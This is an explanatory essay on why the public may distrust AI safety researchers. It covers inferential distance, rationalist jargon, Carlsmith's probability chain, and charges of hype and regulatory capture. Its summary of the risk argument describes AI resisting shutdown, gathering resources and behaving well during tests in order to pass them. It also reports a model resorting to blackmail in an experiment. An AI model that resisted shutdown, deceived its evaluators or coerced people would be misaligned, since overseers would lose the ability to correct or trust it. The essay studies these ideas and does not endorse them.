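# The inferential distance between AI safety researchers and the public, and how it shapes perceptions of their motives

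## What inferential distance means, and who stands at each end

Inferential distance is the number of unfamiliar steps or concepts a listener must take in before a claim makes sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, set out the idea in a 2007 blog post, *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, to explain why experts so often fail to make themselves understood. Many of his early readers later formed a community with a strong interest in the dangers of AI, and the idea is now relevant to how other people see that community. People who work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI sometimes warn that it could wipe out humanity. Some listeners not only disbelieve this but also wonder what the speaker is selling, or what sort of group the speaker has fallen in with.

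### Yudkowsky's 2007 post

Yudkowsky argues that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 hunter-gatherers who had no writing, so everyone in a band had the same background knowledge. In his example, someone who finds an oasis has to tell the others where it is, but doesn't have to explain what an oasis is or why anyone would want to drink from it. An explanation in such a band needed at most one new concept. A modern science can reach conclusions a hundred steps away from anything the public already accepts, but he says people still talk and listen as if the distance were one step.

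The speaker's typical mistake is to go back one step when the listener needs two or more. A biologist defends evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, and the physicist accepts the argument, knowing how well simple theories have done since Newton. Someone who doesn't know that history hears a mildly interesting remark. If the biologist keeps treating it as decisive, this listener sees someone infatuated with a pet idea and too arrogant to consider any other, and the biologist concludes that nonscientists are idiots.

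Yudkowsky also expects listeners to judge the speaker more harshly. He writes that in the ancestral band, a person who said something with no obvious support was taken for a liar or an idiot, and one who then got indignant at the others' doubts was taken for crazy. In his view, a speaker who skips steps today sets off the same reaction. Admitting the distance does not help much, because a speaker who hints that the audience is a dozen steps behind sounds condescending. According to the reference entry on inferential distance at LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded two years later, most people take offence when told the distance is too great.

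The same entry has a plainer version of the evolution example. An explainer could go straight to the evidence with a physicist who had never heard of evolution, because the physicist would already know what evidence is, why scientists prefer simple explanations and that nature behaves in an orderly way. The explainer would first have to teach someone with no scientific background what counts as evidence and why some kinds are worth more than others. That is unlikely to fit into a short conversation, however bright the listener is.

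Some of these claims are better supported than others. The definition only sets out what the term means, and the hundred steps are a figure of speech, since nobody has a unit for a "step". The claim that people overestimate what others know is testable, and psychologists have tested a closely related effect, the curse of knowledge, in the laboratory. The story about hunter-gatherers is conjecture. Yudkowsky offers no data on how such bands explained things to one another, and LessWrong's entry presents the story as an explanation "some people" have attempted. In the comments under the post, one reader proposed a similar theory, that evolution made children credulous and adults sceptical. Another made up an equally neat story for the reverse and asked how anyone would test the original. The claim about overestimation depends little on the prehistory, though, because people might misjudge what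 others know simply because it is hard to imagine not knowing something.

Yudkowsky's account of the listener is also less certain than he makes it sound. The first reader to comment on *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* pointed out that it can be rational to reject a claim when nobody has laid out the steps behind it. Without those steps, the listener cannot tell a true claim from humbug, and believing every such speaker would mean accepting both. The same reader noticed that people do accept some distant claims. Scientists have convinced the public of a great deal that few people could work out for themselves, and humbug has done well too. So distance alone cannot explain why people take an astronomer's word but are suspicious of an AI safety researcher's.

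Another weakness of the idea, which matters more when the subject is controversial, is that a listener can understand every step and still reject the conclusion. One commenter made this point about creationists, who may understand the biologist perfectly well and still disagree. A theory is rather too comfortable for speakers if it lets them attribute every rejection to steps the listener is missing.

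### Who is speaking

Yudkowsky wrote the 2007 post for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. In 2000 he had co-founded the charity now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of very capable AI. In February 2009 he launched LessWrong with the essays he had been writing since 2006, which readers call the Sequences. The site still recommends them to newcomers as background and advises new contributors to get to know its norms and culture. Over months of reading, a long-standing member has therefore covered many inferential steps that an outsider has never seen. The forum's welcome page describes the team that runs it as motivated mainly by the wish for powerful AI to turn out well.

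The people who gathered around the forum and related blogs call themselves rationalists, a name unrelated to Descartes's philosophical tradition. By 2015 activity on the forum had fallen to a fraction of its peak, according to a short history on the EA Forum, and a full-time team relaunched it in late 2017. Meanwhile, prominent writers had left for their own blogs. A wiki history on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's companion site for technical work, calls part of this diaspora the "rationalist movement".

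Effective altruism is a neighbouring movement that tries to find the ways of doing good that achieve most. The wiki history claims it as an offshoot of LessWrong, though it also drew on philosophers such as Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Its early members cared largely about things like malaria nets and deworming, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* recounts. Many then took up longtermism, the view that the enormous number of people who may live in the future should weigh heavily in decisions now. From there it is a short way to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe, and to AI as its likeliest cause. Coefficient Giving, a large funder with roots in the movement, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI between January 2024 and late 2025. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, whose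 article is nonetheless critical of the field.)

Inferential distance can also open up between people who once largely agreed. Some effective altruists did not come to prioritise extinction risk. Berkey, an early member interviewed by the University of Pennsylvania student magazine 34th Street (2026), observed that from a longtermist perspective global poverty becomes "a rounding error" next to extinction. The magazine describes such members as "an epistemic ocean away" from the centre of their own movement.

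Surveys give some idea of how far the two movements overlap. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 respondents (about 22%) called themselves effective altruists. Among effective altruists surveyed, the share who had first heard of their movement through LessWrong fell from 31% in 2014 to 8% in 2020. In a later survey, about 250 effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI, but wrongly expected their fellow members to put AI first. Outsiders are unlikely to judge the movement's priorities more accurately than its own members do.

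AI safety researchers are the people who work on preventing serious harm from advanced AI, whatever their affiliation. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), posted on LessWrong, counts about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 do technical work and 500 do policy, governance or advocacy. These numbers are rough because the author guessed the size of each team from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and a reader objected that the count was too low for Google DeepMind's safety team. The employers listed include MIRI, the AI company Anthropic, the European AI Office, the British government's AI Security Institute and a research group at Peking University.

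Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups in AI safety have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They traced this community through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), summarizing that study, adds that shared jargon helps give the community its influence. The jargon may therefore be useful to the community even though it puts outsiders off.

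*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review of 383 research papers, most of them peer-reviewed, gives a very different picture. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that causes a model to make mistakes. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which includes old LessWrong concerns such as an AI agent that can rewrite its own code. The review also describes safety researchers who share neither the rationalist nor the effective altruist outlook and worry about a public image that ties the whole field to extinction.

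The two studies drew on different sources, so they conflict less than they seem to. Ahmed and colleagues looked at the forums and prize competitions. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched academic databases in November 2023 and left LessWrong out. Their search terms included "robust", which will have caught engineers who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. Neither study gives the share of AI safety researchers who are rationalists or effective altruists, but they do support the view that many belong to neither group, and that the ties are strongest in the part of the field that works on existential risk.

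Some of the disagreement is about what the name "AI safety" covers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) credits the same two with the field's early focus on existential risk, but finds that the field has older roots in safety engineering and the ethics of technology and has broadened since. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against drawing any sharp line between catastrophic risks and other risks. A newspaper reader who sees the phrase "AI safety researcher" cannot tell which sense the writer means.

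### Who is listening

Outsiders here are everyone without a background in these communities. The general public is the largest group. Journalists and politicians are a much smaller one, but they matter disproportionately because most people hear the warnings through them.

People with technical training in AI can still be unfamiliar with the ideas behind AI safety. Of the 111 AI experts who answered the survey in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. Much of the case for extinction risk depends on this idea. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Inferential distance could explain this, but it could be explained equally well by people not bothering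 to read about a danger they already find implausible, and a single survey is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Academics could be as suspicious as anyone. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that until quite recently most of them dismissed people who worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

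### Claim, argument and motive

Saphra's comparison is about the speaker's motive, not whether the speaker is right. An outsider who hears a warning about AI may fail to grasp the claim, for instance that AI could kill everyone within a few decades, or the argument for it. The outsider may also misread the speaker's motive for saying it in public, which could be conviction, money, fear or loyalty to friends.

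The claim usually fits into a sentence, and anyone who has seen a film about killer robots will at least think they understand it. Most of the missing steps are in the argument for it. A listener who doesn't know that argument still has to explain why an apparently sane person has said something extraordinary. Seeing no good reasons, the listener guesses at a motive from the speaker's employer, shares in an AI company, odd vocabulary and circle of friends who all talk the same way. The guess comes easily because it takes few inferential steps, since everybody already knows what greed and group loyalty look like.

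Considering the speaker's motives is reasonable for someone who cannot check the reasoning, because the speaker's interests are relevant evidence. Most people treat a used-car dealer the same way. The mistake is to treat a guess about motive as a reply to the argument, since neither self-interest nor sincerity determines whether a speaker is right. Outsiders may learn something about motive from a resignation, such as the one from Anthropic in September 2026, but it adds nothing to the argument itself. AI safety researchers can make the same mistake by assuming that a critic who has followed every step and found one of them weak must be in denial or in the industry's pay.

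People give three explanations for outsiders' suspicion, and a person can hold more than one. The first, which is closest to Yudkowsky's post, is that outsiders lack the intermediate steps of the argument, so the warnings sound dishonest or mad. The second is that the warnings serve those who give them. Transformer, for example, accuses AI company leaders of playing up catastrophe and then presenting themselves as the good guys who will prevent it. The third is that the warnings come from a closed subculture. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls the AI safety community "insular" and notes that it has its own terminology, and Kleske's hostile primer *Rationalists* (2026) presents the Sequences as the movement's scripture.

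## The view that outsiders lack the steps and the vocabulary

In the most charitable explanation of outsiders' suspicion, nobody is acting in bad faith. The argument that AI could kill everyone is long, most people have heard only its conclusion, and those who know the rest have forgotten how much of it they had to learn.

### From chatbots to extinction

Writers divide the argument up differently. *The Simple Case for AI Catastrophe in Four Steps* (2026), an essay from the newsletter The Linchpin, has four steps. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a study he wrote at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, has six premises. There are other versions in MIRI's *The Problem* and in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from a careers charity in the effective altruism movement. Put together, they come to roughly this:

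1. The companies that now train chatbots will build AI that outdoes the best humans at almost every task that brings money or power. The heads of several of these companies have said that this is their aim. MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying every human in three days.

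2. Many of these systems will pursue goals in the world instead of just answering questions. A factory owner would pay for good advice, but would pay more for a system that runs the whole factory. Long projects also take persistence, and MIRI means little more than that by a "goal". The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, yet it changes its plans to win whatever its opponent does.

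3. Nobody can set those goals precisely or check what they are. Programmers spell out what ordinary software does, but they train a modern AI on vast amounts of text and then reward it for behaving well, which does not reveal what goal lies behind the good behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which favoured humans who left descendants and produced a taste for sugar. That taste served people well until they invented junk food.

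4. Because of instrumental convergence, almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to avoid being switched off. An AI with the job of moving a ball up a hill cannot do it after someone has shut it down or given it another job, so anyone who might do so is an obstacle.

5. People will put such systems to work anyway, and will fail to correct the problem in time. A capable system might behave well during tests in order to pass them, and a company that holds back may lose out to one that doesn't.

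6. In a conflict with such systems, humans lose. The systems might kill people to stop them from interfering, or as a side effect of something else. The Linchpin essay imagines AIs that chill the planet, or remove its atmosphere, because data centres would run better that way.

According to the essay, none of the premises is exotic, and the conclusion feels wild mostly because the situation is wild. That is a fair description of the claims about what companies want to build, but less so of the claim that a machine with a harmless job would resist being switched off, which few listeners will have encountered outside films.

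A listener who hears only the last step of the argument hears a very different claim. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present circumstances, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die. Peter Doocy of Fox News raised this at a White House briefing a few days later. In the transcript in Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*, Doocy tells the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert expects everyone to die unless there is an indefinite pause on AI development. His version leaves out superhuman AI, so AI development itself seems to be what kills people. The room laughed, and Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* records that Jean-Pierre laughed too and remarked on Doocy's delivery. Some of the laughter may therefore have been at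 Doocy, but nobody in the room had been given an argument to consider.

### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a listener hears all six steps and finds each one 80% likely, assuming that the ones before it are true. The listener should then give the whole chain a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%, and so would think the conclusion is probably false despite finding every step likely. To find the conclusion more likely than not, the listener would need to be about 89% sure of every step. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act quickly, and to share that view, the listener would need to be more than 98% sure of every step.

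It is easy to see how both sides come away annoyed. The speaker has watched someone nod all the way through and then refuse the conclusion, which looks like a failure of nerve. The listener thinks the speaker has got carried away. (A 26% chance of everyone dying would still be an emergency, so a listener can think the warning is probably wrong and want governments to act on it.)

Carlsmith did this sum in earnest. He asked whether power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gave these probabilities, each assuming the ones before:

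- 65% that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power
- 80% that there are strong incentives to build it
- 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive
- 65% that some of the unsafe ones seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage
- 40% that this grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity
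- 95% that such an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Few people have studied the steps as closely as he has, and even his later figure may be well below the 26% for the imaginary listener who had just heard them.

Yudkowsky rejects this way of reasoning, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that anyone can break an event into enough stages, give each a moderate probability and get a tiny product, even for events that then happen. The reference entry *Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican nominee. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, and so a 2% chance of winning the nomination. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the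 stages. On Silver's figures, he should then have had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

Yudkowsky gives three reasons why multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages tends to produce estimates that are too low. First, forecasters should estimate each later stage as if all the earlier ones had happened, but they underestimate how much that would change their minds. Someone who had watched Trump win for two months would have revised their whole picture of him. Second, forecasters forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. Trump never had to face the convention fight at the end of Silver's list. Third, people are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the final estimate, and a determined sceptic can always think of more stages.

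Yudkowsky distrusts the numbers people put into the rule of multiplication, not the rule itself, which states that for any three events, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). Another of his bad examples was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He replies that his figures did assume the earlier stages, that he had found no other route worth counting, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He concedes that it is hard to imagine properly what one would believe after several surprises in a row. But he points out that businesses routinely multiply stages to predict how many potential customers will end up buying, and that they do much better this way than by guessing the total.

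Whether the objection holds depends on how the listener arrived at the numbers. It holds against someone who puts a low figure on "people will fail to correct the problem in time" while picturing today's chatbots. If the earlier steps are true, the systems are smarter than their overseers and have reasons to hide things from them, so the figure should probably be higher. The objection also has some force against Carlsmith, since not all his premises are strictly necessary. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He grants this, calls his estimate a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. The objection has no force against a listener who has assumed all the earlier steps and just doubts that training would leave an AI with goals so far from the intended ones.

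Using fewer steps doesn't solve the problem either. Carlsmith warns that a short argument can hide how many separate things have to be true. If each step is 80% likely, twelve steps give 7% and one step gives 80%, and there is no natural way to decide how many steps to use.

Outsiders also have to learn about this dispute. Someone who combines their doubts and arrives at a low probability is told that they have committed a fallacy, and that it was named by the man whose conclusion they were doubting.

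### Two kinds of jargon

Some of the community's words are obviously jargon, such as "coherent extrapolated volition" (roughly, what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed AI experts and found that 77% had never heard this term or had only heard of it. For "instrumental convergence" it was 63%, and the survey's headline figure of 21% counts those who knew the idea well or fairly well. Yet 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much the same idea. Some of them evidently had the idea without the name, so a listener who lacks the vocabulary does not necessarily lack the steps.

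The best-known coinage is p(doom), insiders' shorthand for a person's estimated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Its mathematical form hides how vague it is. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong post from January 2024, Isaac King complained that it could mean the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, within two centuries, or soon after someone builds a superintelligence, among other things. The term also sounds ghoulish to outsiders. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023), which misplaced the brackets in its headline, called it a "morbid question". One of the earliest uses on LessWrong, in 2010, came from a critic who warned readers not to trust a "DOOM-mongering organisation" that wanted their money.

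A listener who hears "p(doom)" knows to ask what it means, but has no such cue when a researcher uses a familiar word in a specialized sense. MIRI uses "alignment" for the technical problem of reliably directing a superintelligent AI at the goals its makers intend, and considers it unsolved. Other people use the word for how well a present-day chatbot behaves. If a company announces that its new model is well aligned, and a safety researcher says that nobody knows how to align AI, a listener who doesn't know the word has two meanings may conclude that one of them is lying.

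"Update" is less likely to mislead. On LessWrong it means changing how strongly one believes something in response to evidence, often only slightly, so a member who has "updated towards doom" may have gone from 10% to 12%. "Rational" causes more trouble, because outsiders hear it as a boast that members are the reasonable ones. The forum applies the word to any way of reasoning that tends to produce true beliefs and good decisions. Its guide for newcomers says members would ideally call themselves "aspiring rationalists", but the phrase is long and people tend to drop "aspiring". When the forum's moderators drafted a guide for newcomers, a reader warned them that the community's talk of "winning" would sound like a wish to beat other people.

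Even the word "AI" can cause confusion. A Finnish data scientist who organised effective altruism events tried for several years to understand why her friends were so worried about AI. For a while she thought the word must have two unrelated meanings. At work, AI was a handy but limited statistical tool, and in effective altruism it was something immensely powerful. Later, on an AI safety course, she read that a system had "deceived" its developers, where she would have said that the people grading its images had made mistakes.

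Psychologists have tested whether unfamiliar words alone cause distrust. But familiar words may do more harm in a conversation like hers, because neither side has a reason to define them.

### The forum's norms

LessWrong's habits of discussion can be misunderstood in much the same way. They make sense among people who share them, but strangers can easily take them for coldness, evasion or the customs of a sect.

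The most conspicuous habit is putting numbers on beliefs. The forum encourages members to write "a 1% chance or lower" instead of "extremely unlikely", and *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the dispute about multiplication, begins by stating 75% confidence in its own claims. Carlsmith prefers numbers to phrases like "significant risk" because they convey his best guess and make productive disagreement easier. But a stranger who hears someone give a 15% chance that everyone they love will die may think the speaker has no feelings about it. One LessWrong member disliked p(doom) for much this reason, and doubted that anyone would tolerate a catchphrase about the probability of a genocide. The numbers also look more exact than they are. Carlsmith calls his own unstable and subjective, but people who quote such numbers usually leave that caveat out.

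AI safety researchers reason about bizarre, extreme cases because nobody can yet experiment on a superintelligence. The expert survey quotes the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who calls this the "philosophy" approach and contrasts it with the engineer's habit of starting from the problems of existing systems. Engineers may take the extreme cases for literal predictions or for science fiction. The Finnish data scientist took the danger less seriously after reading *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, because of its passages about AIs built by aliens in other universes. But when she asked three people with a background in machine learning what had brought them to AI safety, all three named that book.

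Members also bet on their disagreements, because having money at stake discourages people from claiming more confidence than they have. In one case a user paid Yudkowsky $1,000 up front in return for a promise of $150,000 if the user turned out to be right. Another member calculated that, allowing for five years' interest, the promise was worth only about $117,000. To an outsider this may look like a game for people with money to spare. Bets on extinction are odder still. Nobody would be around to collect, so the person who expects extinction has to take the money first and repay it if the world survives. A critic could understandably see that as a loan to someone who doesn't plan to repay it.

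Linking to an old post saves repeating an argument that somebody has already made well, and the forum asks newcomers to find out what others have said before they join in. Well over a hundred later posts and comments link to *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*. But a person who asks a question and gets a reading assignment may decide that the other side has no answer, or that the community treats old posts as scripture. The data scientist's friends sent her links that rarely dealt with what she had asked. If she said she had already read the piece, they might drop the subject and tell her it was fine to have different views.

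Writers who take inferential distance seriously write at great length because they are afraid of skipping a step. Carlsmith's study runs to about 50 pages, with more than 180 footnotes. Linchpin aims to make the simplest possible case and admits that the result is longer than it should be. Readers therefore have to spend hours before they can judge the argument, and they may suspect that a short version would fail. One critic on LessWrong held that accurate forecasts tend to have short, convincing explanations, and found it strange that the community had no central introduction for laypeople. Advocates have since done a good deal of work on shorter versions.

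The habit outsiders probably find hardest to forgive is judging an idea apart from its associations, which some members call decoupling. They do this to avoid rejecting a true claim because unpleasant people believe it or because someone could use it to justify something terrible. Carlsmith, for instance, writes that he does not assume humans should always keep power, and that sharing it with AI systems may one day be right. In context, he is clarifying that his worry is about humans losing power without having chosen to. A reader who sees only the remark may well wonder whose side he is on. In most conversations, people raise an idea because they have some sympathy for it, so a listener who assumes the same here will suspect the motives of anyone who calmly considers handing power to AI systems.

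### When distance becomes an excuse

The main objection to this view is that it can excuse any failure to persuade. One LessWrong reader, rereading Yudkowsky's post, realised that it applied to listeners as well as speakers. The reader concluded that when an expert's argument seems ridiculous or seems to have gaps, the listener should suspect inferential distance, because it is a much more likely cause than a real flaw.

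This advice is the same whether the argument is good or bad. Someone who followed it while listening to a crank would never stop listening, because they would take each new flaw in the theory as evidence of how much they had yet to learn. Someone who applied it to AI would assume that every critic hasn't read enough, no matter how much the critic has read.

The expert survey shows that this can easily happen, even to a careful researcher. Severin Field, who ran it, suggests that the less worried experts may be sceptical more because they don't know the safety literature than because they disagree with it. But unfamiliarity was only weakly linked to lack of worry. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, which would account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field also gave each expert a short text to read, chosen at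 random from three warnings about technology and a magazine article that avoided the subject of extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. This time Field suggests the reason may be that people are defensive and find it hard to change their beliefs.

Either suggestion could be right. Together, though, they attribute scepticism to ignorance before the reading and to defensiveness after it, without allowing that a sceptic might have had a good objection. Some sceptics did offer objections, including one who complained that the text extended a trend line into the future, and that the same reasoning about computer chips would predict transistors smaller than physics allows. In defence of the missing-steps view, the texts took less than five minutes to read, which is too little time to cover much inferential distance.

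Other critics know the material. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Kraus knows MIRI's history well enough to open with its 2022 April Fool's Day post, which announced a new strategy of "death with dignity". A lack of vocabulary is unlikely to explain Kraus's disagreement with Yudkowsky.

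The best reply to the objection comes from Yudkowsky's own post, which puts the burden on the speaker. He writes that a clear argument has to start from what the audience already accepts and build from there, and that if you don't go back far enough, you're "just talking to yourself". On this reading, inferential distance gives speakers no excuse for explaining badly. The idea can also be tested in conversation. If distance is the problem, listeners who can restate the argument in their own words should become less suspicious of the speaker, even if they remain unconvinced. Once a listener can say which step they reject and why, distance no longer explains the disagreement, and the speaker owes them an answer about that step.

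The LessWrong reader's advice also has some merit in fields where outsiders have good independent reasons to trust the experts. A person who thinks they have found a flaw in quantum mechanics after an hour's reading should assume that they have misunderstood it. But AI experts are divided about catastrophe. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that the risks are generally overstated, so a listener who wants to defer to the experts has to choose which ones.

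The Finnish data scientist read the books, took the course and learned the terms, as proponents of the missing-steps view would recommend, but she still did not share her friends' worry. She wrote that it took her far too long to ask them what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always thought the subject important and had started reading because of that. Her circle was small, but if the same is true elsewhere, many insiders started out closer to the conclusion than the people they are now trying to persuade.

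## The view that the warnings serve those who give them

Someone who has followed every step of the argument may still ask who gains if the public believes it. Four answers are common: the warnings advertise the product, they bring in rules that hurt competitors, they draw attention away from harms AI is already doing, or they please the rich donors who pay for them. Critics often aim all four at "doomers", a mostly hostile label for people who think AI may well destroy humanity, but these people have different interests. A chief executive needs customers and investors. An employee may own shares in the company but has no product to launch. Charity staff live on grants, and a professor with a secure job may gain only attention, some of it unpleasant.

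### Danger as advertising

The charge of hype is aimed mainly at company executives. When the head of an AI company says its technology might overpower humanity, the audience also hears that the company is building something enormously powerful. In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two well-known critics of the industry, attacked "end-of-humanity hype" in Scientific American. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article about who profits from fear of AI, gives a more recent example, Anthropic's launch of Project Glasswing. The company announced that the most advanced AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and that there was no way back. The same page listed a price of $125 per million tokens (fragments of text) produced by the model, for a dozen organisations including Apple and Amazon's cloud business.

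Warnings about AI can sound like a sales pitch to people who have heard many of them. Digital Liturgies' *About that viral AI article*, from February 2026, is a book editor's reply to a widely shared piece about how AI was about to change everything. He calls himself "just a normal person who has heard plenty of sales pitches before", and writes that for most of his adult life politicians have told him the next election would decide whether he still had a country. He admits that he hasn't tried the latest models. But he thinks that almost nobody can check these predictions and that the people making them know it, so anyone who asks for money based on them should expect to be asked for results.

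Simple arithmetic shows that a listener in his position is reasoning sensibly. Suppose the listener thinks an executive is 50% likely to be sincere. If sincere executives give such warnings 90% of the time, and insincere ones 60% of the time because fear attracts investors, hearing a warning should raise that estimate only to 60%. If warnings were bad for business, and insincere executives gave them just 10% of the time, hearing one should raise the estimate to 90%. The numbers are made up, but the two results differ only because warnings help business in the first case and hurt it in the second.

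Warnings of danger don't help sell most products. AI may be an exception, because its danger and its usefulness come from the same abilities. An investor who hears that a system could outwit humanity may conclude that it could also do commercial work such as accounting.

If warning of danger were a very effective way to sell AI, though, more companies would do it. Microsoft and Nvidia had as much to gain from excitement about AI as anyone, but in June 2023 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told WIRED that he was not at all worried about AI reaching human level. A few months later Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven. Yáñez-Richards (2026) reported in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that both men were still trying to give the public a more cheerful message in September 2026.

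A defender of the charge could reply that a young company needs to seem important, while an established one needs to keep regulators away. Sam Altman's record fits this fairly well. In 2015, while co-founding OpenAI, he said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. By November 2023, when ChatGPT was a huge success, he no longer thought everyone would go extinct. He may have dropped the warning because it was no longer useful, or because he had changed his mind. But *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that he was issuing loud warnings again in September 2026, when OpenAI hardly needed the publicity.

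Glasswing is ambiguous too. Anthropic limited access to a few customers and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. This is an odd way to profit from fear, although restricting access is also an old sales technique. In other cases, the press has done most of the exaggerating. Anthropic reported that a model resorted to blackmail 96% of the time in an experiment where researchers had deliberately removed every legitimate alternative. Huxiu notes that the rate was zero under normal conditions, but that headlines and short videos mentioned only the 96%.

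The charge fits employees less well. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and shares the worry about extinction, argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies using doom as marketing would not discourage their staff from talking about it. He says that cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, keeps current employees quiet, especially at Anthropic, and that the most worried ones resign in order to speak. He bases this partly on interviews by the research group Palisade Research, most of them with former employees, who may have a grievance. A company might also keep its staff quiet because it wants executives to handle the subject, as companies do with many subjects. Still, warnings from people who have resigned are harder to explain as marketing, since they no longer work for the company.

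The book editor wrote in February that AI had so far produced mainly "porn bots and data centers". In October OpenAI published solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. This weakens the charge that the warnings are hype in one respect, since a company with such results can impress investors without frightening anybody, but it doesn't show that the product is deadly.

### Rules that burden rivals

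On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch's (2025) *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* reports that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes the essay's description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company and the administration agreed in many areas.

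Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or firms within it, shape rules to serve their own interests. Suppose a new law requires safety tests that cost $5 million a year. A company that earns billions would barely notice, but the cost could put a start-up that earns $10 million out of business. A large company might therefore welcome strict rules because they hurt its competitors more. This theory is reasonable, and one way to check it is to read what the company asks for.

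In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for federal law. Its rules would cover only companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The rules would therefore apply to Anthropic and its large rivals but not to the imaginary start-up.

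The company then turned the framework into a draft bill and showed it to a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, and AI safety advocates were furious. Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, including those of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. The campaign group PauseAI US wants to go much further than any of them, as its director, Holly Elmore, explains in an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*.

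| Issue | Anthropic's draft | What independent advocates wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a dangerous model | Only the Commerce Department may act, by asking a federal judge. There must be an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | Mowshowitz: take the model down first and argue about it afterwards |
| State laws | Federal law overrides state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Calvin: states and their courts keep the power to stop a model |
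| Outside evaluators | They register with the government, and the developers may pay them | Bullock: a government licence, so that evaluators don't compete to be the least bothersome |
| Pace of development | No provision yet | PauseAI US: an international treaty to pause the most advanced work |

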